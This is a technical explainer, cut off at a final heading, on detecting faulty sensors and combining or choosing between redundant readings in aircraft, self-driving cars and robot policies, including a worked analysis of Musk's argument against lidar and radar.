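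The calculation must not depend on the sensors it is meant to check, and this is easy to get wrong. Aircraft normally use the vane's angle to correct the air pressure reading from which they compute airspeed. On the second 737 MAX flight, the uncorrected pressures on the two sides matched, but the faulty left vane made the corrected left pressure too high and the left airspeed too low. In the formula, a low airspeed reduces Q and increases α. The estimate from a virtual sensor that used the corrected left airspeed would therefore have moved towards the faulty vane's reading. The design avoids this by using uncorrected air data.

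The developers tested the system by simulating a bias, a drift or a frozen value in one vane. With only a rough value for the aircraft's weight, the system missed no faults in climb, descent or cruise, but it wrongly rejected a sensor in up to 7.2% of runs. In stall manoeuvres, false alarms reached 28.8% and the system missed 5.6% of biases. Most of these errors came from the inaccurate weight, which shifts the calculated angle. The developers then measured the average offset between the calculated angle and the vanes while the vanes agreed, and subtracted it. This removed the false alarms in climb, descent and cruise and cut them to between 1.2% and 2.8% in stalls. The system now missed only 7 of 250 frozen vanes in stalls.

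These are good results, but the developers injected faults only into a vane, not into the GPS or the other inputs to the calculation. The correction also reduces independence somewhat, because a bias common to both vanes would look like a weight error and the software would subtract it.

### Knowing how a sensor fails

Boeing chose a different way to identify a faulty vane on its new 737-10, which still has two vanes. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors, each of which checks whether a vane is behaving as a healthy one should at a particular moment. The vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose lifts at takeoff, then return to near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A bird strike can damage a vane, making it swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice, so the software treats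 that combination as a sign of damage. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show whether the left or right vane has failed.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for past vane failures and say that the monitors would have caught every one. Their account gives no false-alarm rate, and catching past failures does not guarantee that the monitors would catch a new kind. The system was part of the flight tests that ended in July 2026, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). US law will require this system or an equivalent on newly built 737 MAX aircraft from one year after the 737-10's approval, and on all those in operation from three years after approval (Federal Register notice, 2025).

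Berdjag and colleagues use the same principle for a sensor whose reading oscillates. They pass each sensor's signal through a filter that turns the start of an oscillation into a sudden step, which a threshold can detect. The filter processes each sensor separately, so it works even when voting no longer does. In simulations with one of three sensors already out of service, it detected an oscillation in a second sensor within 0.22 to 0.40 seconds. The software also needs data on what the flight controls are doing, or it could flag a real movement of the aircraft as a fault.

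In the running example, a frozen camera would be easy to recognise in this way. Healthy camera readings scatter by about 2 m, so ten identical readings in a row would indicate a camera fault even if the radar were the only other sensor. A constant bias can't be recognised this way, because biased readings move and scatter just as healthy ones do.

### Tests between many components

A driving system has many components to compare, and each comparison involves only a few of them. Antonante and colleagues combine the results in a diagnostic graph, which links every test to the faults that could make it fail. The list of passes and failures is called a syndrome. With a camera, a radar and a lidar, and one test for each pair, the syndromes are:

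| What is faulty | Camera–radar test | Camera–lidar test | Radar–lidar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and radar, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and radar, with the same error | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The simplest algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the pattern of passed and failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the radar and the lidar, but those two agree with each other, the smallest explanation is a faulty camera. Equal errors in the radar and the lidar would also produce this pattern, but that explanation requires two faults. The algorithm fails when the camera and the radar share an error, because the test results are the same as for a faulty lidar, and it wrongly identifies the lidar as the faulty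 sensor.

A graph is k-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the faults when there are at most k of them. This is true exactly when no two sets of up to k faults can produce the same syndrome. Two sensors with one test are only 0-diagnosable, because the test fails whether the camera or the radar is faulty. The three sensors in the table are 1-diagnosable.

Antonante and colleagues give conditions that guarantee k-diagnosability when every test compares two items and is reliable unless both are faulty. There must be at least 2k + 1 items, as in the voting rule. Each item must appear in at least k tests, and there must be enough tests between different groups of items. Five sensors that are all tested against each other can therefore reveal any two faults. If the sensors are instead tested in a chain, each compared only with the next, the sensor at the end appears in only one test.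 When its neighbour is faulty, that test can fail whether or not the end sensor is faulty too.

The reliability of the tests matters as much as their number. Antonante and colleagues applied 18 tests to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The tests compared the obstacles found by the lidar, camera and radar detectors and the fusion module, and checked for missing or extra objects, position differences of 2.5 m or more and conflicting labels. If each test fails whenever anything it checks is faulty, the graph is 5-diagnosable. If a test may also pass when everything it checks is faulty, the graph is only 3-diagnosable. If a test may pass despite any fault, the graph is 0-diagnosable and there is no guarantee. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, and the smallest-set algorithm treated all the tests this way in the experiments.

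Even without a guarantee, the algorithms identified most faults correctly. Blaming everything involved in a failed test was 84.9% accurate, and choosing the smallest set of faults was 91.1% accurate. A probabilistic model that learned how reliable each test was reached 93.3%, although it found only about two-thirds of the faults. Always blaming the less reliable component, in the fixed order camera, lidar, fusion module, radar, was 92.4% accurate. Like the 91% in the running example, that accuracy depends on knowing beforehand which component fails more often.

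In another simulation, the radar detected a deer crossing the road but the camera did not. The monitor identified the camera's miss 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped briefly when the deer left the radar's field of view, because the camera and the lidar both missed the deer, so no test could fail.

### Finding a faulty sensor from outside a walking policy

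Many sensors on a walking robot have no duplicate, and the company that operates the robot may not have access to the inside of its policy. For this situation, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, built a monitor that uses only the policy's inputs and actions. The policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes. They tested the monitor on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, walking at 0.5 m per second. A single sensor fault, a gyroscope bias of 0.3 radians per second (about 17° per second), stopped the robot from walking in all 16 trials.

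The monitor contains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the policy so that an engineer can see what each input contributes. It predicts the target for each of the 12 joints as a regular gait plus a correction:

target = gait + correction

correction = baseline + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₇

The gait depends only on the commanded speed and the phase (the robot's position in its walking cycle). Each of the 57 inputs contributes a term c, which equals the input multiplied by a weight that varies with the phase. The software limits the total correction to 0.15 in either direction. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the surrogate to 64,000 examples of the policy's behaviour, plus 32,000 from runs in which the policy and the surrogate took turns controlling the robot. The surrogate does not control the robot after that.

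The monitor compares each correction with its average at the same phase during healthy walking. If a joint's correction is more than two standard deviations from that average, the monitor flags it and calculates how much each input contributed to the difference. Suppose a correction is normally 0.02 and is now 0.08. The gyroscope's contribution is 0.05 higher than usual, a knee sensor's is 0.02 higher and the gravity reading's is 0.01 lower, which together account for the excess of 0.06. The monitor adds each of these changes, including the negative one, to the score for that input. It repeats this for every flagged joint and moment, then identifies the sensor with the highest total as faulty.

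A repair step then changes the reading from the sensor judged faulty before it reaches the policy. If the sensor's readings normally vary a lot over the walking cycle, the software replaces the reading with the sensor's usual healthy value at that point in the cycle. Otherwise it estimates the bias and subtracts it. When the sensor at the rear-left thigh joint had a constant offset, this repair raised successful walks from 3 of 16 to 16 of 16.

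Ziegler and colleagues injected 37 faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropout and spikes. They compared several ways of deciding which sensor was faulty. They then tested the repairs on 20 of the faults in 640 episodes of 20 seconds each, half of which included a push. A successful walk meant staying up for the whole episode and keeping close to the commanded speed and direction.

| How the faulty sensor was chosen | Faults identified (of 37) | Successful walks (of 640) |
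|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Largest deviation from healthy readings | 8 | 248 |
| Surrogate made of decision trees | 5 | 277 |
| Structured surrogate | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Correct answer supplied | 37 | 451 |

The plain deviation test treats the sensor whose readings are furthest from normal as faulty. Repairs based on it led to slightly fewer successful walks than no repair. Repairing the wrong sensor leaves the fault in place and replaces a good input with a bad one. The test probably does badly because a robot acting on a faulty gyroscope walks strangely, which makes the readings from its healthy joints abnormal too. The decision-tree surrogate predicted the policy's healthy actions as well as the structured surrogate did, but it identified only 5 faults, so accurate imitation alone does not make a surrogate useful for diagnosis.

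The gradient method measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to each input, which requires access to the policy network. It identified six more faults than the structured surrogate, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11), but produced fewer successful walks on the Go2. On two other four-legged robots, the Go1 and ANYmal C, it produced 602 successful walks out of 704, compared with 570 for the surrogate. An engineer with access to the network therefore has no clear reason to prefer the surrogate.

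The 429 successful walks came from offline diagnosis, in which the monitor was given 16 earlier recordings of a fault already known to exist. In the online version, it had to detect, identify and repair the fault within a single episode, and the robot walked successfully in 382 of 640. The monitor raised an alarm in 454 of these episodes, usually about 5.5 seconds after the start, the earliest the rules allowed. It raised none in 64 healthy episodes, but these total only about 21 minutes of walking, and the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.7% per episode. The experimenters also told the monitor whether the sensors were noisy, which a robot in the field would have to infer.

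All these comparisons depend on the phase, which the monitor gets from the contact sensor in the front-left foot. This sensor resets the monitor's clock each time the foot touches the ground. If it is faulty, the monitor may compare every other reading with the wrong part of the walking cycle. Ziegler and colleagues tested three faults in this sensor separately. The robot walked successfully in 71 of 96 episodes with repair and 76 without, compared with 75 when the sensor was healthy. The policy handled these faults without repair, so the test could not show whether the monitor can repair a harmful fault in the sensor that sets its clock.

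The choice of faults also inflates the overall result. During development, Ziegler and colleagues selected ten of the faults partly because the monitor had performed well on them in early tests. For the nine of these that they repaired, successful walks rose from 92 to 219 of 288, or from 32% to 76%. For the other eleven repaired faults, they rose from 167 to 210 of 352, or from 47% to 60%. The second result is probably a better guide to how the method would handle a new fault. Ziegler and colleagues note that they tested only one policy, entirely in simulation, and had to fit a separate surrogate for each robot. They leave simultaneous faults and tests on real hardware to future work.

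## Combining the sources or choosing between them

After checking for faults, an agent still needs a distance to act on. If both sensors are working properly, it should combine their readings, because the combined estimate is more precise than either reading alone. If one is faulty, the combined estimate includes part of that sensor's error.

### The best average of two healthy sensors

A combined estimate is a weighted average of the two readings, where w is the camera's weight:

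x̂ = w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂

Because the weights add up to one, the estimate is right on average whenever both sensors are. If their noises are independent, its variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, so w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², which is why engineers call the method inverse-variance weighting. In the running example, the camera gets 1/5 of the weight and the radar gets 4/5. In case one, the combined estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 42 = 43.6 m.

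This estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89 m (variance 0.8), slightly better than the radar's 1 m. A plain average of the two readings, 46 m, would have a standard deviation of 1.12 m, worse than using the radar alone. A noisy sensor can therefore improve the estimate only if it is weighted correctly.

The derivation assumes that both sensors observe the same thing and that neither is faulty. In case one, the probability that neither is faulty is about 94%, and allowing for the other 6% moves the estimate by only 15 cm, to 43.75 m.

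### A belief with two peaks

In case two, where the camera reads 54 m and the radar 42 m, inverse-variance weighting gives 44.4 m. The calculated standard deviation is still 0.89 m, because it depends only on the sensors' noise and not on how far apart the readings are. But the probability that neither sensor is faulty is now only 0.5%.

An agent that allows for faults could instead average over the possibilities. If only the camera is faulty, the agent's best estimate is 42 m. If only the radar is faulty, it is 54 m. If both are faulty, the obstacle could be anywhere from 0 to 100 m away, so the best estimate is the average, 50 m.

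0.497 × 42 + 0.497 × 54 + 0.005 × 44.4 + 0.0005 × 50 ≈ 48 m

The correct mean is 48 m, and no other single number has a smaller expected squared error. But it describes the obstacle's position poorly, because neither sensor supports it. The obstacle has a 34% probability of being within 1 m of 42 m, 19% of being within 1 m of 54 m, and 0.3% of being within 1 m of 48 m.

The agent's belief has two peaks, and the agent should store both with their probabilities. A later reading or a third sensor can then eliminate one of them. If the software keeps only the mean and standard deviation, as an ordinary Kalman filter does, it loses the two alternatives. One remedy is to run a separate filter for each possibility and update their probabilities as readings arrive. The best action depends on how bad the consequences of each mistake would be.

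### One cause or two

People combine their senses in a similar way. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the listener assumes the moving mouth and the sound have one cause. The illusion would fail if the puppet were across the room. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues modelled this in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007) as an observer who first judges whether a sight and a sound have a common cause.

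Let x_V be the position where the observer sees a flash and x_A the position where the observer hears a sound, both blurred by noise. C is the number of causes, and p_common is how probable a single cause was before the signals arrived. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a single cause:

P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) = p_common · p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) / [p_common · p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) + (1 − p_common) · p(x_V, x_A | C = 2)]

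Writing P₁ for this probability, the observer's estimate of the sound's position is

Ŝ_A = P₁ × (estimate from both signals) + (1 − P₁) × (estimate from the sound alone)

The estimate from both signals weights each one by the inverse of its variance. It also includes a weak prior that things are straight ahead, which acts like one more noisy reading at 0°.

To test the causal inference model, Körding and colleagues presented brief flashes and sounds at five positions, from 10° left to 10° right. The 19 people whose data they analysed pressed one button for where they saw the flash and another for where they heard the sound. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in the pooled responses, compared with 56% for a model that always fuses the two signals. A model that never fuses them also fitted the data worse than the causal inference model, but much better than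 the model that always fuses them.

The fitted noise was 2.14° for vision and 9.2° for hearing, and p_common was 0.28. Putting these values into the formula for a sound heard straight ahead gives:

| Flash seen at | Probability of one cause | Estimated position of the sound | Estimate if always fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |

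The flash at 20° moves the estimate less than the flash at 5° because the observer has mostly concluded that it is unrelated. The shift from combining the sources to separating them is gradual, and *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review, finds the same partial fusion at intermediate distances across behavioural studies.

For a car, two causes may mean two objects. The radar could be measuring a motorcycle at 42 m while the camera measures a van behind it at 54 m. Both sensors would be working correctly, but any average of their readings would put a single obstacle in the empty space between the two vehicles. The software should therefore check whether the readings come from the same object as well as whether a sensor has failed. The model of Körding and colleagues covers only the first check because it doesn't include faulty sensors.

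The model averages over its two possibilities, the same operation that gave the unhelpful 48 m. This version fitted people's responses better than one that chose the most probable position. Averaging does little harm here because hearing is imprecise. With the flash at 5°, the two possible estimates for the sound are less than 5° apart, well within its 9.2° of noise, so they form a single broad peak. In case two, the peaks stay separate because they are 12 m apart and only 1 or 2 m wide.

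Deciding to separate two signals also introduces a bias. In an earlier experiment that Körding and colleagues reanalysed, people who judged that the flash and sound had different causes pointed slightly away from the flash. People make this judgement more often when noise pushes the perceived sound away from the flash, so the perceived sounds in those trials are displaced in that direction on average. The same would happen in a car that treats readings as separate whenever the gap between them is large, since some of those gaps would be large only because of noise.

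### Reducing the weight of outliers

Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme readings without calculating the probability of a fault. Inverse-variance weighting chooses the x that minimises the sum of the squared scaled residuals, ((yᵢ − x)/σᵢ)². Squaring gives a distant reading a very strong pull. The Huber estimator, a common robust alternative, squares small residuals but lets the penalty grow only in a straight line beyond a cutoff c. This multiplies a reading's usual weight by

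min(1, c / |u|), where u = (y − x)/σ

Tukey's biweight goes further and reduces the weight of distant readings to zero. The soft vote that Berdjag and colleagues proposed for aircraft sensors works similarly.

If the camera reads 54 m, the radar reads 42 m, and a lidar as precise as the radar reads 43 m, inverse-variance weighting gives 43.8 m. The Huber estimator with c = 1.5 gives 42.9 m. The biweight with its usual cutoff of 4.685 gives the camera zero weight and produces an estimate of 42.5 m.

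Robust weighting is less useful with two sensors. In case two the Huber estimator gives 42.75 m, close to the radar reading, because the radar has less noise. A fault in either sensor is equally likely, so the estimate favors the radar without evidence that the other sensor is the faulty one. The biweight has two equally good solutions, 42 m and 54 m, and an algorithm searching for the best one will return whichever is nearer its starting point. A designer who sees only the output would not know that two solutions had tied.

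The causal-inference model also reduces the influence of distant signals, but it uses an explicit probability that depends on the prior p_common. Engineers can adjust p_common when conditions change and pass the resulting probability to the planner. Robust estimators are simpler and need no fault rates, so they are a sensible choice when there are many sensors and only a few are likely to be wrong.

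### Musk's argument against lidar and radar

Some developers avoid having to combine different sensors by using only one kind. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in May 2021 in favour of cameras alone. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), a hostile article, quotes his posts at length. By contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses cameras, lidar and radar.

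His argument needs four premises:

1. Conflicts between the sensors are common.
2. The car cannot resolve them well.
3. Resolving them wrongly costs more than going without the extra information.
4. Using one kind of sensor avoids the problem.

**Conflicts between separate detectors are common.** The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared disagreed about nearly a third of real objects, mostly because the lidar detected objects that the camera missed. Removing the lidar would have avoided those conflicts, but the car would have missed the objects.

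In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that Waymo's system builds one view from all its sensors instead of building a separate view from each and comparing them. Each sensor has an encoder, a network that converts its raw data into features, and the system combines these features to build the view. It therefore needs no rule about which sensor overrides the others, but the sensors can still contradict each other. The network weighs them in a way it learned in training, and engineers may find it harder to notice when it weighs them badly. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, keeps the sources separate. According to Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, its robotaxi platform runs a camera system alongside a lidar and radar system, each designed to drive safely alone.

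Musk's claim that the car cannot resolve sensor conflicts well is right for two equally reliable sensors with no other evidence, since case two is an exact tie. But a car usually has other evidence. A third sensor raised the probability that the camera was at fault to 99%. Knowing the driving conditions can help as much. If driving into low sun raised the camera's fault rate to 1 in 10 while the radar's stayed at 1 in 1,000, the camera would be at fault in about 99% of such conflicts.

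In an August 2026 talk reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Dolgov similarly said that the three kinds of sensor complement each other because different conditions degrade each one. Musk objects that lidar performs poorly in snow, rain and dust. If so, the car can take that into account too, because it can often detect the weather.

Sometimes the best way to resolve a conflict between sensors is to trust a single weak signal. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov described a Waymo car that detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The cameras couldn't see the person, but a few lidar pulses had bounced under the bus and picked up the person's moving feet. A simple majority vote would probably have discarded the lidar signal. The company chose this anecdote, so it shows that processing sensor data jointly can work, but not how often it does.

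Tesla's experience is better evidence for Musk's view. According to notes by kvynlim, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reported in 2021 that the new camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the earlier one with radar, meaning that fewer of its detections were false and it missed fewer objects. But Miller describes Tesla's earlier radar as a separate stream with hard overrides, so the comparison may reflect that radar and the way Tesla combined it with cameras more than fusion in general. Musk told Electrek in 2021 that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars did exist and have since become common.

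**A wrong resolution costs more than the missing information.** The running example can test this. Suppose the car notices every faulty reading as a conflict and then picks one of the two sensors at random. The probability that it acts on a faulty reading is

0.000999/2 + 0.000999/2 + 0.000001 = 0.001

That equals the risk of using the camera alone. If the sensors are equally reliable, choosing between them at random is no riskier by this measure than using one, and any evidence about which sensor is wrong makes using both safer.

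The result changes if the second sensor is much worse. If the radar fails 1 time in 100, the car acts on a faulty reading 0.55% of the time with the coin toss, over five times the camera's own failure rate. Musk's claim could be true of a poor sensor that gets too much influence. A designer can avoid this by following the camera in every conflict, which carries the same risk as having no radar and still provides a warning. However, the car may brake for false alarms, and the extra sensor adds complexity, as Dolgov concedes.

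Waymo claims that the missing information is valuable, calling multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company found perception far better with all three kinds than with one or more removed. That is the right kind of comparison, but Axios gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result.

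**Using only one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between different kinds, but not the faults that cause them.** In case two, a car with only the camera would read 54 m and have no radar reading to compare it with. If the obstacle were really 42 m away, the car would overestimate the distance by 12 m. Tesla's cars have eight cameras with overlapping views, which can also disagree. Dolgov noted, in remarks quoted in the forum post *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, that redundancy need not involve different kinds of sensor. But the cameras are all vulnerable to glare and fog, so the car must detect poor visibility from the images themselves.

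The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has found evidence that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can fail to do this. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until just before the crash. Tesla later updated the software that detects poor visibility, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

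The first premise is largely true and the fourth is false. Whether the other two are true depends on the quality of the extra sensor and how the system uses it. Musk also said that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor conflict. Electrek points out that Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with employees on board, and Waymo (2026) describes a growing freeway network.

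### Tesla's case at its strongest

The better argument for cameras concerns cost and learning, and it holds even if a second sensor doesn't make a car less safe. According to Miller's history of the dispute, Tesla argued in 2019 that people drive mainly by sight and that road signs, signals and markings are designed for sight, so the images must contain the necessary information. Cameras are also cheap. At that time Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo might carry more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. Cheap hardware lets a company sell more cars, collect more examples of rare situations and train a better network. In 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of data from its driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million.

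On this view, money and engineering effort spent on lidar could do more good elsewhere. This is reasonable, and better camera software can reach a large fleet quickly. But the cost difference has shrunk: Miller reports that the price of one maker's automotive lidar fell from about $75,000 in 2007 to around $500 by 2020 at production volumes. More data also cannot restore an image washed out by glare, although it may teach the car to slow down.

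Dolgov accepts part of Tesla's case. He told the August 2026 audience that cameras are a reasonable choice for roughly matching human drivers or for building a driver-assistance product. But for full autonomy that is much safer than a human driver, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* also quotes him as saying that the different sensors are "not backups to each other". A year earlier, another Waymo executive, Srikanth Thirumalai, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Mathews 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Lidar and radar can both improve normal performance and provide backup, but a system that depends on cameras, lidar and radar for its normal performance will lose some of it when one fails.

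Tesla has not been entirely consistent either. Miller reports that the company reintroduced a high-resolution radar in late 2023 and fed its data directly into the neural network. But NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, so it is unclear what part the radar plays, if any.

### What the safety record can decide

Waymo's driverless cars use several kinds of sensor, including lidar. Electrek reports that, by the company's own analysis, they had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles with no driver than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That result would be hard to explain if conflicts between sensors made such cars inherently dangerous, but it does not show that the cars would be less safe without lidar.

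According to Miller, Tesla reports about 2.9 million miles between major collisions for supervised FSD, compared with 505,000 for the average US driver. With supervised FSD, a person is watching the road and ready to intervene, so the FSD figure measures the driver and the software together.

Tesla's driverless record is too short to settle the matter. Electrek puts it at 380,000 miles by August 2026. An average driver would have about 0.75 major collisions over that distance and a 47% chance of having none, so even a record with no major collisions would be weak evidence. Tesla would need about 1.5 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower major collision rate than the average driver, and far more to show that they match Waymo.

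More miles would still not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies also differ in their maps, software, roads and speeds, and sensing is only one cause of crashes. Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* reports that a Waymo car with a full set of sensors hit a utility pole in 2024 because its software misjudged how to respond to the pole. Thirumalai himself said in 2025 that the lack of comparable safety metrics ruled out a statistical comparison between Waymo and other systems.

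NHTSA is investigating whether FSD, in about 3.2 million Teslas, detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time. The investigation can establish a defect and lead to a recall. But nine crashes don't give a crash rate without a matching count of safe miles in fog and glare, and they don't show how many crashes radar would have prevented or caused.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us", including test records and underlying data. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, gives 12 August as the deadline. If those records compare the same cars with and without radar, they would be more direct evidence about Musk's argument than the crash totals of two companies.

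## How learned policies come to trust one input over another

An engineer who writes a fusion rule chooses each sensor's weight and can work out what will happen when the readings conflict. A network that takes in all the readings together learns its weights in training. Ordinary training data contain very few conflicts, so how the network handles one is largely a by-product of how it learned.

### Why agreeing sensors teach no rule for conflict

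Suppose two driving policies brake for any obstacle closer than 48 m. Policy A has learned to use the camera's distance and policy B the radar's. While both sensors report the true distance, the two policies always act alike and earn the same reward, so no test on clean data can tell them apart. If the camera reads 54 m and the radar reads 42 m, policy A keeps its speed and policy B brakes.

The same thing shows up in the algebra. Let a very simple network estimate the distance as w·y₁ + v·y₂, where w is the camera's weight and v the radar's. If both readings equal the true distance x, the average squared error is

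(w + v − 1)² × (average of x²)

This is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to one, so training has no reason to prefer any of them.

| Camera weight | Radar weight | Output when both read 50 m | Output in case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 m | 54 m |
| 0 | 1 | 50 m | 42 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 m | 48 m |
| 2 | −1 | 50 m | 66 m |

The last network is perfect on clean data, yet in case two it puts the obstacle farther away than either sensor does.

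Real sensors are noisy, and the noise adds 4w² + v² to the error, which favours the inverse-variance weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But the network has little incentive to learn them. If distances range evenly from 0 to 100 m, a network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 3,333 m². Using the camera alone cuts this to 4 m², and the best weights cut it to 0.8 m². Once the network has learned to copy the camera, only about 0.1% of the original error is left to remove. Even the best weights account only for the sensors' noise and not for their faults.

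A larger network could represent a rule such as "use the radar when the two differ by more than 9 m". But healthy sensors almost never differ by that much, so training hardly ever rewards the rule.

### The easiest input wins

*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) hypothesises that a network with several kinds of input comes to rely mainly on the one it learns from fastest.

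A network can come to rely on one sensor over another just because that sensor's weight grows faster during training, regardless of which sensor is more precise. Suppose the simple network receives 3x from the camera and x from the radar, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the camera's weight is always three times the radar's. Training stops when the output is right, at weights of 0.3 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar. The camera then supplies 0.3 × 3 = 90% of the output and the radar 10%, even though the radar is more precise, and the output in case two is 52.8 m.

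Robots usually rely most on vision. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested how much such models use the arm's own position readings. With noise in these readings, the success rate was 93%. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 97% of the time on a set of simulated tasks when the reported position was completely corrupted. But when the same noise reached the motor controller, a 2 cm error cut success from 96% to 47%.

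This model would have scored as very robust in a test that introduced faults only in the position sensor, because it ignores that sensor. For the same reason, it cannot fall back on the sensor when the camera fails.

### Robots with black and frozen cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested how two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, respond when a camera fails. The models controlled a simulated arm, using one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist. In some runs one camera's image went black, and in others it froze, so the model kept receiving an old but clear picture. The other camera and the arm's joint and position readings kept working throughout.

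With normal images, π0.5 and GR00T nearly always succeeded. When the scene camera was black from the start, success fell to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T. When it froze, neither model exceeded 9.3%. The wrist camera mattered more. Success fell to 12% to 13% when it was black and to at most 3.6% when it froze.

A frozen camera creates a true conflict between sources, because the live readings show the arm moving while the image shows it standing still. The models handled this worse than a missing image. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, their commands pointed in almost the same direction as in normal runs, but by steps 50 to 79 the two directions were essentially unrelated. The arm also moved more violently. With GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen wrist camera, compared with 3.3% with a black one.

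The arm's own readings helped mainly when the image was missing. Suh and colleagues trained versions of both models without these readings. These versions did 11 to 12 percentage points worse when the scene camera's image was black, but only 1 to 7 points worse when it was frozen, where success was already very low. A real robot arm running π0.5, however, succeeded in nine of ten trials with a black image and five of ten with a frozen one, but failed every trial in both conditions without its own readings. Ten trials is a small number, but the readings clearly can help with a frozen image in some tasks.

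### Dropping sensors during training

The oldest remedy is sensor dropout. In each training example, the software blanks one or more randomly chosen sensors, usually by replacing their values with zeros, and the network has to produce the right output from the rest. A network that relied only on the camera would fail whenever the camera was blank, so the network has to learn to use the radar as well.

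Training with missing sensors can make a network's estimates less accurate. If the simple network trains equally often with both sensors, with only the camera, and with only the radar, the weights with the smallest total error are two-thirds each. At a true distance of 50 m, the output is then 66.7 m with both sensors and 33.3 m with one. A real network can do much better because it can detect which inputs are blank and adjust, but it has to use some of its capacity to do this.

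Dropout trains a network to handle missing inputs, but in case two the network receives both distances, and both look ordinary. Its training never included a sensor that reports a wrong value with no indication of uncertainty.

Random dropout may not remove the preference for one input. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. Its policy received camera images, a written instruction and motor currents, which reveal contact with objects. The researchers estimated the policy's reliance on each input from the network's attention weights, which set how much each piece of input contributes. With random dropout, vision had 95% of the attention at the end of training. The dropout rate had fallen back to zero by then, so the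 last part of training used complete inputs.

Their own method blanks whichever input receives the most attention and adds a term to the training objective that rewards an even spread of attention. Attention ended at 37% for vision, 34% for motor currents and 29% for the instruction. The robot then attempted six tasks five times each, first with working cameras and then with all camera images blanked at random in 10% of the moments when the policy planned its next movements.

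| Training | Successes with working cameras | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The fall from 14 to 2 is too large to be chance, and targeted dropout clearly prevented it. Random dropout's failure is harder to interpret, because that version also lacked the term for even attention. But with targeted dropout the robot never closed the zipper, which the ordinary policy did three times in five. Shikada and colleagues suggest that weaker reliance on vision may make precise grasping harder, though they have not established this. Spreading attention evenly across the inputs is also an arbitrary goal, because they are rarely equally informative.

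### Training on realistic faults

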